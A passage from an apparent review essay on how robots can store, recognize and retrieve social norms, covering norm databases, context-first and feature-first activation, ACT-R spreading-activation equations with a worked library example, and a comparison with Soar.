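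Norms also depend on the activity and how it combines with the role. In *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) point out that it is normally fine to drink soda while working, and fine for a waiter to drink soda, but not fine for a waiter to drink soda while working. The robot can't work out the norm for the combination from the norms for its parts, so the combination needs its own entry. Logicians call this kind of reasoning non-monotonic because a new fact can cancel a conclusion that was sound without it.

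Entries that name particular people and objects cause a different problem, since they stop working when a new robot arrives or the meeting moves to another room. Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2018), in *Norms, Institutions, and Robots*, solve this by writing norms in abstract terms and adding a separate map to the real place. They call the abstract part an institution. It consists of roles, actions, artifacts (the objects that matter to the norms) and the norms themselves, such as "the customer pays before the waiter serves food." The map, which they call a grounding, has three parts:

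- It assigns each agent, human or robot, to a role.
- It matches each abstract action with behaviors that the agents can carry out.
- It matches each artifact with a physical object.

In the café, the delivery robot's role is server when it brings an order and customer when it fetches a coffee for somebody upstairs. The norms for each role stay the same, and only the robot's role changes. Likewise, "screen" can refer to the wall display in the boardroom today and a portable one elsewhere tomorrow. Each norm also needs to be defined by something the robot can measure. For silence, Tomic and colleagues suggest a limit on a behavior's volume setting.

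Before it uses a map, the system checks that every agent can do what its role requires and that each role has the right number of agents. A robot without arms would fail the check for a role that requires holding doors open. Tomic and colleagues demonstrated the framework with a game in which a catcher chases a runner between letters on the floor, and the runner must say a word that begins with each letter. Two robots played first, and when a child then took over as runner, only the assignment of roles changed.

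The demonstration shows that the norms can be reused, but two limits would affect the delivery robot. An agent can have only one role at a time within an institution, so a courier that hands over one coffee and then queues for another has to change roles in between. Tomic and colleagues also leave open what happens when institutions overlap, as when children play a game at school and the school's rules still apply. The robot would face this problem in every room on its floor, because the building has its own rules.

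### A store with 155,000 entries

Ziems and colleagues built a much larger, hierarchical store of 155,423 norms. The top level consists of settings, such as a restaurant or an elevator. Each setting can have conditions about the surroundings (for example, the time of day or the country) and about people's roles, their attributes and what else they are doing. A norm has 2.6 of these conditions on average, most often about attributes and roles.

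To fill it, Ziems and colleagues had the language model GPT-3 suggest roles and behaviors for each setting. They then gave paid annotators a setting and a behavior, and asked for situations in which the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for instance, is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is checking in. Starting from the behavior produces contrasts that people might not think of if asked only for the norms of a dentist's office.

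When other people checked a sample of the entries, a majority judged only 55% fully correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in background. For example, one rater marked honoring one's ancestors at Cambodian New Year as unexpected, apparently without knowing the custom. All the annotators were English speakers in the United States in 2022. When a version of GPT-3 from that time wrote the conditions, raters judged 61% of the results correct, although its situations seemed more conventional.

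For a robot, the labels may be a bigger problem than the errors. "Expected" covers both duties and things people will very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both forbidden behavior and behavior that is merely very unlikely. The labels don't record whether people demand the behavior of each other. A robot that treated everything "unexpected" as prohibited would avoid many harmless actions. Ziems and colleagues call the norms descriptive and warn against using them as advice. A designer could still take candidate norms and conditions from the store and check them with the people in the building.

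### Surveys, teachers and text

Surveys suit the first version of a store. They reach many people, so the designer can measure agreement on each norm. Malle and colleagues recommend combining surveys with training materials, manuals and interviews to produce a "starting norm base". People from the community would then play a text-based game with the system. The system would propose actions for a task, and the players would correct the context, add missing norms or adjust the strength of existing ones. Malle and colleagues had not fully tested this method when they published it in 2020.

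Malle and colleagues explain why watching people isn't enough to identify norms, although it would be easier. When people obey a prohibition, there is usually nothing to see. Following a prescription is more visible, but so are things that many people simply want to do, such as eating ice cream at the beach.

A robot can ask a human partner about the actual place it is in. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot. An experimenter drove it to ten locations on a university campus, two each of five kinds: bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens. At each, Pepper guessed the kind of place, and the experimenter confirmed or corrected the guess. Pepper then asked up to three randomly chosen questions about which of its six actions were permissible there: talking loudly, talking quietly, being quiet, listening, watching and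 walking. Three questions took about ten seconds.

Pepper ended up with intervals for 24 of the 30 combinations of place and action. Talking loudly, for example, was permissible in kitchens but not in the other four kinds of place. The intervals are less trustworthy than they seem, because Pepper set an interval to [1, 1] or [0, 0], meaning complete certainty, after one answer. Eighteen of the 24 intervals have one of those values, and the other six reflect contradictory answers from two locations of the same kind. Three questions at each of ten locations allowed 30 answers. The six contradictory intervals account for 12 of these, which leaves one answer for each of the 18 "certain" norms. Whenever Pepper asked the same question in two places of the same kind, it therefore got opposite answers.

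In one of the contradictions, the experimenter answered that talking quietly was not permissible in the first library but was permissible in the second, and Pepper changed the norm's interval from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. If both answers have equal weight, the interval should be [0.5, 0.5]. Even that would be misleading if the two libraries have different rules, because the store would then need a separate entry for each library.

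The study shows that a robot can collect norms in conversation in little time. It gives less evidence about the quality of those norms, because the experimenter based the answers on earlier studies of people, and Ayub and Wagner did not have the robot use the norms to choose actions, leaving that for future work. A better robot would start each interval at [0, 1], narrow it gradually, and ask its three questions about the widest intervals instead of choosing at random.

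### Norms for people and norms for robots

All these sources mainly record what people expect of other people, but a building's users might hold a robot to different norms. For example, they may not mind a visitor looking around the reading room but object to a robot with a camera doing the same.

In the Pepper study, "watching" meant capturing images through the camera, and "listening" meant processing incoming sound. The experimenter answered that watching was not permissible in bathrooms but listening was fine. The answer about listening is sensible for a person, who can't help hearing things, but many people would probably object to a live microphone there. These answers came from only one experimenter, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it is.

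In experiments on life-and-death dilemmas, people have sometimes applied different norms to a robot than to a human in the same position, but there is little direct evidence on whether they do the same with everyday norms, such as those for queues and quiet rooms. Before assigning a role, Tomic and colleagues check only whether the robot can do what the role requires, not whether people would accept a robot in it.

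A designer can reduce the risk by asking questions about the robot itself, such as "What should this robot do here?", and by adding actions that only a robot performs, such as recording or charging at a wall socket. The designer can also give less weight to entries from surveys about people, using the reliability weights in the format of Sarathy and colleagues. If such a survey counts for half as much as a direct answer about the robot, half of its mass becomes uncommitted. The interval for "being quiet is obligatory" then widens from [0.9, 1] to [0.45, 1], and the norm becomes a higher priority for further questions.

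## Recognizing the context first or responding to single features

A robot that has stored many norms still has to work out which ones apply from what it sees and hears. In their 2019 paper on norm competence, Malle and colleagues describe two ways to do this. Both go back to models of how a situation activates norms, explored in *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, a 2015 conference paper that later became a book chapter.

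In context-first activation, the robot collects features until one context is more likely than any other, then activates the whole set of norms stored for that context. The features can come from its sensors or from information it already has, such as a floor map or a calendar. Bicchieri's script theory gives a similar account of how norms are activated in people.

In feature-first activation, each feature activates its own norms. Malle and colleagues' examples of features are a chair, someone else's phone and someone giving a speech. The robot never decides what kind of situation it is in. It relies on the right features occurring together, so that the norms they activate add up to the right set.

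Context-first activation also needs a rule for combining features. In the format of Sarathy and colleagues, a norm applies only if every condition on its list holds. Malle and colleagues consider a long list of this kind implausible. If a library had to have shelves, desks, readers and silence, a single noise would mean it no longer counted as one. They suggest adding up the evidence into an overall estimate, so that "library" can still be the most likely context when some of the usual features are missing.

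### One floor, three situations

Suppose the delivery robot knows three contexts and gives each of them points for every cue it detects. The points in this table are invented.

| Cue | Library | Boardroom meeting | Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelves | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| People sitting quietly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| One person addressing a group | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Cups or glasses | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| People standing and chatting | 0 | 0 | 2 |

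On an ordinary afternoon in the library, the robot sees shelves and people sitting quietly. The library gets 5 points, the boardroom meeting 3 and the café none. If the robot recognizes the context first, it activates everything stored for the library, including norms whose cues it can't see yet. For example, if the staff expect couriers to leave parcels at the front desk, the robot is ready to do so before it can see the desk.

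If the robot responds to single features, the shelves activate the norm about volume, which is also correct. But the front-desk norm stays inactive until the robot sees the desk, and in a corner with only computers, the robot may have no cue for the volume norm either.

The boardroom is harder for a robot that recognizes the context first. From the doorway, the robot sees the wall of books and people sitting quietly, so the totals are again 5, 3 and 0, and it activates the library's norms. It keeps its volume down, which also suits a boardroom, but the norms about waiting for a pause and staying out of the way of the screen are inactive. Once it detects that one person is addressing the others, the boardroom scores 6 points and the library 5. The outcome depends on how long the robot looks before it decides.

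The feature-first route works well here because it activates the right norms without the robot recognizing that it is in a boardroom. The books activate the volume norm, the speaker activates the norm about pauses, and the screen activates the norm about not passing in front of it.

In the evening the library hosts a reception, where guests stand between the shelves, holding glasses and talking at normal volume. The totals are now 3 for the library, 2 for the boardroom meeting and 5 for the café, so a context-first robot might treat the reception as a café and call out a guest's name across the room. A floor map would make a different mistake more likely. If the robot's position on the map adds 3 points for the library, the library wins 6 to 5, and the robot whispers to guests who cannot hear it.

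When the host begins a speech and the chatting stops, the totals without the map become 3, 5 and 3. "Boardroom meeting" is the wrong label, but its norms are appropriate until the speech ends.

A feature-first robot doesn't apply the café's norm about calling out names, because it sees no order to deliver. However, the bookshelves still activate the norm about volume, which doesn't apply during a reception. The robot has no way to tell that the reception should cancel the effect of the shelves. If guests line up for drinks, the line also activates the norm about joining the queue. The robot should follow that norm if it is fetching a drink, but not if it is bringing more glasses.

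A robot that recognizes the context first has the complete set of norms if it labels the context correctly, but a wrong label affects many norms at once. Misreading a single feature usually affects only the norms linked to that feature, though a robot that responds to single features can never be sure it has seen every one that matters.

A designer could adapt either robot to the reception. The context-first robot needs a fourth context, "library, during a reception", which someone has to anticipate. For the feature-first robot, the designer could link the volume norm to "shelves, and nobody chatting" instead of to shelves alone, but with each such exception the feature looks more like a small context. Even "someone giving a speech" isn't really a single feature. The robot can detect a chair from one image, but to detect a speech it has to work out who is talking, who is listening and whether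 this has lasted more than a few seconds.

Malle and colleagues regard relations of this kind as the main obstacle for both routes. A context often depends on who is doing what, in which role, and where. Recognizing a relation can take anywhere from a moment to several minutes, and there are far too many relations to check. A room with twenty people and objects in total has 190 pairs, and each pair could be related in many ways.

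In 2019 they wrote that recognizing such relations was out of reach for artificial agents. By 2026, *NormAct* was testing whether planners notice norms from visible evidence in eleven types of everyday task. The robot must be able to reach the goal both with and without breaking the norm, which guards against an easy mistake in scoring.

### Letting norms and contexts narrow each other down

Malle and colleagues suggest a procedure that combines the two routes. First, a few conspicuous features activate a few norms. Because most norms belong to few contexts, even a small set of active norms can suggest which context the robot is in. The robot then looks for features that are typical of that context and few others to confirm or refute its guess.

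At the boardroom door, the procedure could go like this:

1. The books and the quiet activate the norm about volume.
2. In the robot's store, that norm belongs to the library and to boardroom meetings, so the café drops out.
3. The robot looks for something that separates the two contexts that are left, such as a person addressing the others or a screen that everyone is facing.
4. It finds the screen, settles on "boardroom meeting" and activates the remaining norms for that context.
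5. It checks the guess against people's behavior. If a latecomer walks around behind the chairs to avoid crossing in front of the screen, the guess becomes more likely.

The robot saves work in the third step because it looks for specific relations instead of scanning the room for every possible one. To check whether people are facing the screen, it can run a visual routine, a short sequence of operations that tests one relation. Malle and colleagues add that if a robot works only in a nursing home or a cafeteria, its designer can supply a list of reliable indicators for the few contexts it will encounter.

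Some of the norms that start the process are more informative than others. The doorway rule eliminates no contexts, the volume rule leaves two, and joining a queue identifies the café. Prescriptions should generally work better than prohibitions because they are more specific to their scenes.

The robot could also count the same evidence twice. If the books activate the volume norm, and the robot then treats the active norm as a further sign that it is in a library, it still has no evidence except the books. Malle and colleagues propose that the robot test the further norms a context predicts by watching what other people do, or by calculating how likely those norms are to occur together with the ones already active. Watching people adds new information, while the calculation only reuses what the robot has stored. The calculation can therefore show that a guess is consistent, but it shouldn't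 make the robot much more confident.

At the reception, the combined procedure does better than either route alone. The glasses and the chatting suggest a café, so the robot looks for a counter with staff behind it and finds none. The shelves suggest a library, but nobody is reading, and the robot can easily detect that forty people, nearly everyone there, are breaking a library's norm about volume.

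The robot has now ruled out every context it knows, so it can ask somebody or copy the volume of the people around it. The published description of the procedure doesn't cover this case. The procedure is only a proposal, and Malle and colleagues report no test of it.

### What researchers have built

The Pepper robot that learned norms from an experimenter's answers also had to recognize what kind of place it was in, which is a simple form of context-first activation. At each location, Pepper turned its head from side to side and filmed for about half a minute. A neural network that other researchers had trained on many photographs of places converted each image into a list of numbers. Pepper grouped similar images of each kind of place and stored the average of each group. It used the distance between a new image and the nearest average to decide whether it had already learned that kind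 of place, and a second, smaller network chose the label.

Ayub and Wagner report that Pepper was right in four of the five locations of a new kind and in four of the five of a kind it had seen before. They conclude that the results "clearly show" that the method works. Some of the locations were difficult (the two bathrooms looked very different), but eight successes out of ten are compatible with any true success rate from about 44% to 97%. And the first location was easy, because "new" was the only sensible answer.

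Pepper needed about 47 seconds at each location, which is slow for a courier passing through a door. Its method would probably still label the library a library during the reception, because it sorts places by how they look and uses no information about time, roles or what people are doing. Pepper did not act on the norms, so the study does not show what a wrong label would have led to.

Ribino and Lodato (2018), in *Human-Robot Social Interactions*, describe a robot that is much closer to the feature-first route, because a single event activates each norm it applies. The robot has three norms: greet people when you meet them, apologize if you bump into someone, and give up your seat to an elderly person. On an errand to collect a packet from a post office, it bumps into someone and adds an apology to its plan. Later it sits down, an elderly person comes in, and it changes its plan again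 to give up the chair.

In a fuller account of the approach, Ribino, Lodato and Infantino (2018), in *Handling robot sociality*, write a norm as a list of five elements:

$$n = \langle p,\ qs,\ \rho,\ \varphi,\ d \rangle$$

Here $p$ is the position or role the norm is for, $qs$ is the social value behind it (such as politeness), $\rho$ is the action or outcome, $\varphi$ is the condition under which the norm applies, and $d$ marks the action as desirable, undesirable or indifferent. The robot keeps a list of what is currently true. For each value it is pursuing, it finds the norms whose conditions match the list, combines the outcomes they call for into one goal, and plans how to reach it.

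Ribino and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated version of Nao, a small humanoid robot. Three details of the design would matter for the delivery robot:

- Any fact that is not on the robot's list counts as false. If the robot has not noticed the elderly person, it treats the person as absent rather than looking again.
- The robot joins the required outcomes with "and". If two norms that serve politeness call for speaking up and for keeping quiet, the result is a goal that no plan can reach.
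- Each norm creates expectations about what will happen next. If people disappoint these often enough, the robot gives up the whole value. A robot that expected replies to its greetings could therefore stop giving up its seat after an hour among silent readers.

The post office scenario shows that norms can change a plan while the robot is carrying it out. It provides little evidence about context, because none of the three norms mentions a post office, and people would welcome an apology or a free seat almost anywhere. The greeting norm would have been a harder test if the same robot had then gone to a library, where it shouldn't greet everyone it meets. Ribino and Lodato used only one scenario, so they never put the robot in a second place where the same event called for different behavior.

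Rato, Mascarenhas and Prada (2020), in *Towards Social Identity in Socio-Cognitive Agents*, propose a design that keeps the idea of a context but lets several be active at once. Its basic unit is the cognitive social frame, which has three parts:

$$\text{CSF} = \{\text{construal},\ \text{fitness},\ \text{cognitive resources}\}$$

Construal selects the perceptions that matter to the frame and gives them a social meaning, so "person with a book" may become "fellow reader". Fitness measures how well the frame suits the current situation. The cognitive resources are what the agent should use while the frame is active, which can include norms, beliefs, goals and planning methods.

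In each cycle, the agent first interprets its perceptions through the frames that are already active. It then gives every frame a salience score, which rises with the frame's fitness and the agent's preference for it. Frames that score above a threshold become active, and the agent acts with the resources they contain. Rato and colleagues use the example of a football coach whose son plays badly. He sees a problem for the team as a coach, but a boy who deserves a chance as a father. Both interpretations are active at once, and the agent's other processes have to resolve the conflict.

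With this approach, the delivery robot would not have to choose a single label for the evening. "Library", "reception" and "guide" could all be active, although the robot would still have to decide which frame's norm about volume to follow. Rato and colleagues include preference because they want agents that balance social pressure against their own inclinations. Preference needs more caution, though, because a robot that preferred its library frame would keep following the library's norms for longer than the evidence supports.

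The filtering can also keep the robot from correcting a wrong guess about the context. As in the combined procedure, the current guess directs attention, but here it also determines which perceptions reach the rest of the system. If the robot mistakes a reception for a library and the library frame discards glasses as irrelevant, the robot can't use them to test whether a reception frame fits. One remedy would be a frame that is always active and lets anything unusual through. Rato and colleagues present the design as a conceptual model and report no experiment with it, so their paper doesn't show how often an agent would fail to correct its guess.

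### When people are still settling the context

Both routes treat the context, or the features that matter, as already present when the robot arrives. Arnold and Scheutz (2022), in *Extended Norms*, argue that this isn't always so. They draw on the "extended mind", the philosophical idea that thinking can happen partly outside the head, for example in a notebook. In their view, norms also depend on cues in the surroundings and on what people do in a given situation. What counts as a context, and what a norm requires within it, may not be fully specified, and the people and machines involved may have to negotiate it. A robot can get some of the guidance it needs only by acting and interacting with others.

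Four students might push two library tables together in the evening and begin to talk in low voices. If one of them asks a nearby reader whether they are disturbing her and she shakes her head, quiet talk becomes acceptable at that end of the room. A robot that arrived a minute earlier could not have recognized this norm, however good its cameras, because the people there had not settled it yet.

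Other researchers share the underlying view. In *Navigating the normativity of behaviour settings*, Di Rienzo, Myin and van Dijk describe an alternative to the usual assumption that people carry rules for each situation in their heads. The alternative is that the norms are in the practices and situations themselves, and people do not need an internal copy. *Making Place for Social Norms in the Design of Human-Robot Interaction* argues that norms regulate interaction in real time, and that people rely on changing information about each other's attention, intentions and emotions.

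A defender of context-first activation could reply that a negotiated context is still a context, and that the robot only needs a way to learn the result. In the framework of Tomic and colleagues, the robot could replace one institution with another when somebody says "we're having a meeting here", even though nothing in the room has changed. It could also ask, as Pepper did when it checked its labels. This works once people have agreed, but any label would be premature while the students and the reader are still working out the context.

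A robot that responds to single features can handle people's signals more naturally because it doesn't need to label the context first. A shake of the head, a raised hand or a finger on the lips can each be a feature with its own norm, and the robot can respond to it at once. But these signals are brief and ambiguous, and their meaning depends on what somebody has just asked. If the robot missed the student's question, it could mistake the reader's shake of the head for a complaint about the noise.

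How much the objection matters depends on how often people renegotiate a context while the robot is there. On most visits to the café or the library, the norms are already settled, and recognizing the context is enough. The combined procedure can also handle some of the other cases, because it treats the context as a guess that it can revise when people's behavior contradicts it.

Neither reply deals with the effect of the robot's own actions, however. Suppose the courier robot rolls into the boardroom during a presentation, and the speaker stops to look at it. The robot detects a pause, which its norm requires it to wait for, and announces its delivery. To avoid this, it would need to keep track of its recent actions and recognize that it caused the pause.

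## Retrieving norms from memory by spreading activation

Once a robot has recognized the library, or only its bookshelves, it still has to find the relevant norms in memory. With one reliable label, it could look up every norm stored under "library". If it has several cues that each point to several norms, it must add up the evidence and decide how much is enough. Spreading activation does both, and cognitive scientists have specified it in enough detail to program. However, they developed it to explain how people remember facts, and nobody appears to have demonstrated a robot that retrieves its norms this way.

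### From word networks to ACT-R

Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus gave the theory its classic form in 1975. They described memory as a network of concepts, with stronger links between more closely related ones. Thinking of a fire engine activates that concept, and the activation spreads to "red" and "truck", growing weaker as it goes. This could explain why people recognize a word faster after reading a related one.

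In Anderson's (1983) theory, retrieval takes longer when more paths fan out from a concept, because less activation goes down each one. The evidence included an experiment Anderson had published in 1974. People studied 26 sentences such as "A hippie is in the park" and then judged whether test sentences had been among them. They took 1.11 seconds to recognize a sentence when its person and place had each appeared in only that sentence, and 1.36 seconds when each had appeared in three.

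In *The Connection Between Associative Memory and Semantic Similarity*, this "fan effect" also appeared when the sentences used different words with related meanings rather than repeating the same words.

Anderson's theory grew into ACT-R, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture supplies the memory systems and basic processes of a mind, and whoever builds a particular model adds the knowledge. In *An Integrated Theory of the Mind*, Anderson, Bothell and colleagues describe ACT-R as a set of modules for perception, goals and memory. The modules place small packets of information in buffers, and rules respond to patterns in those buffers.

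### The equations

In ACT-R, the activation of a stored item depends on its history and on the current cues. For a norm $i$ and cues $j$:

$$A_i = B_i + \sum_j W_j S_{ji}$$

$A_i$ is the norm's activation. $B_i$ is its base level, which depends on past use, not on what the robot currently perceives. $W_j$ is the weight of cue $j$, and $S_{ji}$ is the strength of the link from that cue to the norm.

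Brasoveanu (2015), in *Intro to the ACT-R subsymbolic level for declarative memory*, gives the base level as:

$$B_i = \ln\left(\sum_{k=1}^{n} t_k^{-d}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the norm has been used, $t_k$ is the time since the $k$-th use, and $d$ is the decay rate, usually 0.5. With that value, a use 100 seconds ago adds 0.1 to the sum, and a use 10,000 seconds ago (nearly three hours) adds 0.01. Frequent and recent use both raise the base level.

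The cues share a fixed total weight $W$, normally 1, so each of $m$ cues has a weight of $W/m$. The strength of a link depends on the cue's fan:

$$S_{ji} = S_{\max} - \ln(\text{fan}_j)$$

The modeler chooses the constant $S_{\max}$. In the ACT-R Tutorial's *Activation and Context* (2005), the fan is the number of items that contain the cue, plus one because the cue is also associated with itself, so a fan of 2 means the cue is linked to one norm. If a cue and a norm have no link, the strength is 0.

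Activation also varies randomly from moment to moment. The last equation turns a norm's average activation into the probability of retrieving it:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(A_i - \tau)/s}}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is the activation at which a norm has an even chance of retrieval. The noise parameter $s$ controls how sharply that chance changes as activation crosses $\tau$, as the course *KT Learning Lab 5* explains. With a small $s$, retrieval is almost all or nothing.

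The tutorial uses these ideas to reproduce Anderson's experiment. In its model, retrieval time shrinks as activation grows, and everything else, such as reading the words and pressing a key, takes a fixed 0.83 seconds. With two parameters adjusted to the data, the model took, for example, 1.08 seconds where people took 1.11, and 1.34 where they took 1.36. The fit is good, but a model with adjusted parameters should come fairly close to nine averages that mostly rise together.

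### A worked example in the library

Suppose the delivery robot enters the library and detects bookshelves, readers and a phone on a table. "Keep quiet" is linked to the shelves and readers, and "answer when called" is linked to the phone. The phone isn't ringing, so only "keep quiet" is applicable. In this invented example, $W$ is 1/3 for each cue, $S_{\max}$ is 2, both base levels are 0, $\tau$ is 0.5 and $s$ is 0.25.

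| Cue | Fan | Norms linked to it | Link strength | Activation passed to each norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookshelves | 2 | 1 | 2 − ln 2 = 1.31 | 0.44 |
| Readers | 3 | 2 | 2 − ln 3 = 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Phone | 6 | 5 | 2 − ln 6 = 0.21 | 0.07 |

"Keep quiet" receives 0.44 from the shelves and 0.30 from the readers, for a total activation of 0.74. This is 0.24 above the threshold, so the robot retrieves the norm 72% of the time. "Answer when called" reaches only 0.07, and the robot retrieves it 15% of the time. Each percentage is the chance that one norm's activation is above the threshold, so the two don't have to add up to 100.

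Now suppose the library is unchanged, but the robot has been answering calls at a reception desk all week and the base level of "answer when called" has risen to 0.7. Its activation becomes 0.77, slightly more than that of "keep quiet", and its chance of retrieval rises to 75%.

### Habit can outweigh relevance

This reversal takes little practice. Because the base level is a logarithm, doubling the number of times a norm is used, with the same timing, adds ln 2, or about 0.69. The cues from the shelves and the readers had put "keep quiet" ahead by only 0.67, so if both norms had started with equal histories, using the other norm twice as often would have been enough to cancel that lead.

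With these settings, the cues can add at most 1.31 to a norm's activation, even if every cue points only to that norm. A norm that the robot has used four times as often as another would therefore have the higher activation regardless of what the robot saw. At a base level of 0.7, the robot would retrieve "answer when called" 69% of the time with no phone in the room.

The base level makes sense for human memory, because a fact that someone has needed often is likely to be needed again. It suits norms less well, because how often a robot has answered calls at the reception desk is a poor guide to whether it should answer one in the library.

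Retrieval can also reinforce itself, since many models count each retrieval as a use. *Regulating Ruminative Web Browsing Based on the Counterbalance Modeling Approach* used ACT-R to model how people keep returning to the same products online. When the model's memory had only base-level activation, it converged on a single item. In the same way, a robot that retrieved the wrong norm would become more likely to retrieve it again.

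A designer could limit the base level, count a use only after somebody has confirmed that the norm applied, or keep a separate count for each context. The designer could also leave out the base level, but some norms depend on it. "Keep the doorway clear" applies everywhere on the robot's floor, so no cue distinguishes the situations where it applies. A fixed base level above the threshold would keep this norm active without cues.

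### Cues that many norms share

The phone contributes little because it is linked to five norms. *Parsing Model and a Rational Theory of Memory* explains why this part of the equation works this way. The more stored items a cue appears in, the less well it predicts each of them. Most social norms involve people, so "there is a person here" would be an almost useless cue for a robot.

A cue linked to many norms can have a negative strength, so that detecting it makes those norms less active. With $S_{\max}$ at 2, for example, a cue linked to seven norms has a strength of 2 − ln 8, or −0.08, which reduces their activation slightly. Modelers usually choose an $S_{\max}$ large enough to keep every link positive, which means above 4.6 for a cue linked to 100 norms.

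More specific cues work better. When the library phone rings, the robot needs both "answer when called" and "keep quiet" in order to answer in a whisper, and a 15% chance of retrieving the first norm is too low. If the designer stores "ringing phone" as a separate cue linked only to "answer when called", that norm's activation rises to 0.44 and its chance of retrieval to 44%. The chance is still below half because the cue has only a third of the total weight. Raising the cue's weight to 0.6 increases the chance to 76%, but leaves only 0.2 each for the shelves and the readers, which lowers the chance of retrieving "keep quiet" from 72% to 44%.

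Irrelevant objects also take weight away. If the robot also detects a clock and a potted plant, neither linked to any norm, each of the five cues has a weight of 0.2, and "keep quiet" again drops to 44%.

The fixed total models a limit of human memory. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996), in *Working Memory*, asked people to remember a string of digits while solving an equation. Making either task harder worsened performance on both, and most errors came from retrieving the wrong item. ACT-R accounts for this by limiting the total activation the cues can supply. A robot has no such limit, so its designer can give each cue its own weight and then adjust the threshold so that a busy room doesn't activate too many norms.

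The designer can also replace the fan formula with counts. The formula gives a cue the same strength for every norm it is linked to, but Brasoveanu's notes explain that it stands in for something more informative:

$$S_{ji} \approx \ln\frac{P(i \mid j)}{P(i)}$$

A cue's strength for a norm is the logarithm of the ratio between how often the norm is needed when the cue is present and how often it is needed overall. The same kind of ratio to chance was useful for linking norms to each other. In the 20 invented visits to the robot's floor, "wait for a pause" applied on six, all of them boardroom meetings. If the robot saw somebody addressing a group on exactly those six visits, that cue has a strength of ln(1/0.3), or 1.20, for the pause rule. Its strength is only 0.36 for "keep your volume down", which applied on 14 visits, and 0 for the doorway rule.

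Counts can also produce negative links, so that a queue at a counter makes the volume rule less likely. The counts need smoothing, because a cue and a norm that have not yet occurred together after only 20 visits would otherwise have a strength of minus infinity.

### Related words and opposite norms

Instead of counting, a designer could measure links by similarity of meaning, using a language model to estimate how closely any two phrases are related. But opposite norms, such as "talk to visitors" and "don't talk to visitors", are closely related, so a cue that activates one would probably activate the other. The activation equation also has no term for whether a norm's conditions hold.

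Malle and colleagues leave open how people suppress norms that are related in meaning but belong to different contexts. A robot can do this by testing the stored conditions of each norm on the short list that activation produces and discarding the norms that don't fit. For "answer when called", it would check whether the phone is ringing. This avoids testing every norm in the store. The check can't recover a norm that activation missed, so the activation threshold should be low enough to let in some norms that the check will remove.

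### How Soar differs

ACT-R is mainly a tool for modeling people, while Soar, another long-established architecture, is mainly for building artificial agents. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how their memories differ, and several of the differences would matter for norms.

In ACT-R, activation spreads one step, from the contents of the buffers to the items in memory that share them. In Soar, it can spread through several levels, up to a limit the designer sets, so a café sign could activate "café", then the norms linked to it, and then other norms linked to those. Each further step brings in more norms that are less certain to be relevant.

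ACT-R and Soar normally retrieve an item from memory only in response to a request. ACT-R also supports spontaneous retrieval, in which the most active item enters the memory buffer without a request if the buffer is empty and the item's activation is above a threshold. In Soar, an operator (the architecture's unit of deliberate action) has to start the retrieval as part of solving a problem, according to *Knowledge Management in the Companion Cognitive Architecture* (2024). A robot that has to decide to look up the norms about phones has already realized that phones matter, so a Soar designer would need a general rule, such as "look up norms whenever you enter a room or somebody new appears".

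An ACT-R agent can retrieve from one memory for facts. A Soar agent can retrieve from a semantic memory for facts and an episodic memory that automatically records snapshots of what the agent was perceiving and doing. Given a partial description of a situation, the episodic memory returns the most recent episode that matches it fully, or the closest match if none does.

Both architectures allow only one retrieval at a time, so when three norms apply to one phone call, the robot would have to query memory repeatedly. Laird notes that both can inhibit items they have just retrieved, so the same norm need not come back every time. ACT-R can also blend all the matching items into a weighted average. Blending would be risky for norms because if the volume limits for the library and the café both matched, the blended limit could be wrong in both rooms.

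Neither architecture lets the agent read or change activation values directly, so a robot that discovered it had retrieved an inapplicable norm could not simply lower that norm's base level. Laird suggests that future versions might let an agent read the activation of a retrieved item as a sign of how confident it should be. A delivery robot could use this to decide when to ask somebody.

Soar also lets a designer do without activation by writing norms as elaboration rules, which add information to working memory while their conditions hold and remove it when they stop holding. The norm "in the library, keep quiet" would then be active exactly as long as the robot believed it was in the library, and habit and related meanings would have no influence. But the rule would not fire if one of its conditions was missing, whereas activation can retrieve a norm from partial evidence.

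The method in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) comes fairly close to what a robot would need for norms. A Soar agent learns words from an instructor and stores how each one relates to what it perceives. It retrieves the best match from memory, with a preference for recent and frequent items. It can search from the word "red" to the color or from the color to the word. The same ability would help a robot work back from an active norm to the contexts it might be in. However, the agent's entries were about the meanings of words, and none specified what it should or shouldn't do.

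### Checking prohibitions against a planned action

People seem to recall many prohibitions only when they consider the prohibited action. A robot could therefore search its norms twice, first using the scene as a cue and then, once its planner has proposed an action, using that action as a cue.

In the library example, suppose the readers' other norm is "don't phone anyone in here", which is also linked to the phone. In the scene, this norm receives activation of 0.30 from the readers and 0.07 from the phone. The total of 0.37 is below the threshold, and the robot retrieves the norm only 37% of the time. Suppose the planner then proposes phoning the person who ordered a parcel, and the robot searches with two cues, the readers and the action of phoning (which has a fan of 2). With a weight of 1/2 on each cue, the norm's activation rises to 1.10 and its chance of retrieval to 92%.

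Missing a prohibition one time in twelve is still too often for anything serious. A robot doesn't have to reproduce the noise of human memory, so it can index its prohibitions by action, look up every entry for phoning, and test the conditions of each. The amount of computation then depends on how many prohibitions concern phoning, not on the size of the whole store. A finished plan with six steps requires six lookups, plus more if the robot has to change the plan.

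The robot still has to describe the action in terms that match the prohibition. To find the rule about the speaker and the screen, it could simulate its route, work out what the route involves, and use the results as further cues.

If retrieval is noisy, an empty result is also ambiguous, because there may be no prohibition or the robot may have failed to retrieve one. Whether the robot should then go ahead depends on the action, and Olson's work makes that choice explicit.

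### Logical checks in SocialBot

Olson built such a check on plans in his 2025 thesis, using logic instead of activation. His program, SocialBot, talks to members of a computer science department through Microsoft Teams. It learns what food, drinks and academic topics they like and passes this on to others, subject to each person's wishes. A person might tell it "You must share my likes about AI" or "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates." SocialBot turns each statement into an entry with a context, a behavior and an evaluation, such as "impermissible".

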